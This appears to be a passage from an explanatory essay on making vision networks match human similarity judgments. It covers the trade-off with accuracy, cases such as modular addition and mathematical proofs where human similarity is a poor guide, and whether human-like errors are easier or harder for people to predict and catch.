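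Other kinds of resemblance to people can trade off against accuracy. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation, which usually raise classification accuracy, consistently moved networks away from human perception of image distortions. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that when one small network was fine-tuned on brain recordings, its match to the brain rose from 0.529 to 0.535 while its task accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Neither result concerns judgments of what objects are, so they don't contradict the AligNet gains, but they are evidence against treating human-likeness as a single quality that always improves networks.

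### Where human similarity is a poor guide

Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that they assume tasks that people design or can easily solve. For protein folding or drug design, they say, a network should be aligned with the physical laws that govern the system. Xiao and Tadano's results fit this view, since the ranking of elements they took from a crystal network worked better than one based on standard chemical properties.

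Modular addition is an example of a less human arrangement working better. Most people would say that 50 is more similar to 51 than to 58, but the network analysed by Nanda and colleagues places numbers on five circles, and 50 and 58 are neighbours on one of them. None of the circles follows counting order. Moving them all towards that order would leave the right answer's score barely above the scores of the numbers next to it.

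In proofs, too, a small visible difference can matter a lot. The equations x² + y² = z² and x³ + y³ = z³ look almost the same, but the first has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers and the second has none. Expert judgments of similarity might still be useful here, because a mathematician wouldn't judge the equations by appearance. But experts can also share a mistaken idea of what is alike, as the alchemists did.

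### Accuracy and predictable failure

A human-like network could be worth having even if it were no more accurate than others, because people might find its mistakes easier to predict. Suppose two networks each classify 1,000 photographs, and a person has time to check the 100 that people find hardest. The more human-like network makes 50 errors, 45 of them among those 100. The other makes 30, spread evenly across all the photographs, so about 3 are among the 100. If the checker corrects every error they see, the first network is left with 5 errors and the second with about 27.

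After retraining with AligNet, networks were more often uncertain where people hesitated. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured a network's uncertainty by how evenly it divided its probability among the three pairs in a triplet, and compared this with how long people took to choose. On triplets from three different categories, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards.

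Human-like similarity may also make a network's workings easier to understand. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) measures *feature interpretability* by how well a person who has seen what a feature responds to can predict where it will respond in a new image. By this test, general-purpose networks and those trained without labels were consistently harder to interpret than networks trained on labels. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found a strong correlation between how interpretable a model's features are and how well the model matches people's broad similarity judgments. It found no significant correlation between interpretability and how much a model relies on the same parts of an image as people do.

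This seems a better reason for alignment than the few-shot gains, most of which an unadjusted teacher could produce. It is still partly a conjecture, because a network that is uncertain about the same odd-one-out choices as people may not make the same classification mistakes. One could test it directly by asking people to predict which new photographs a network will misclassify, and comparing their accuracy before and after the network is aligned.

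Human-like errors can also be harder to catch. The example with 1,000 photographs assumes that the checker gets the hard ones right. If the network mistakes a wolf for a husky because the two look alike to people, a hurried checker may well make the same mistake and approve the answer. A stranger error, such as calling the wolf a teapot, is harder to foresee but much easier to notice.
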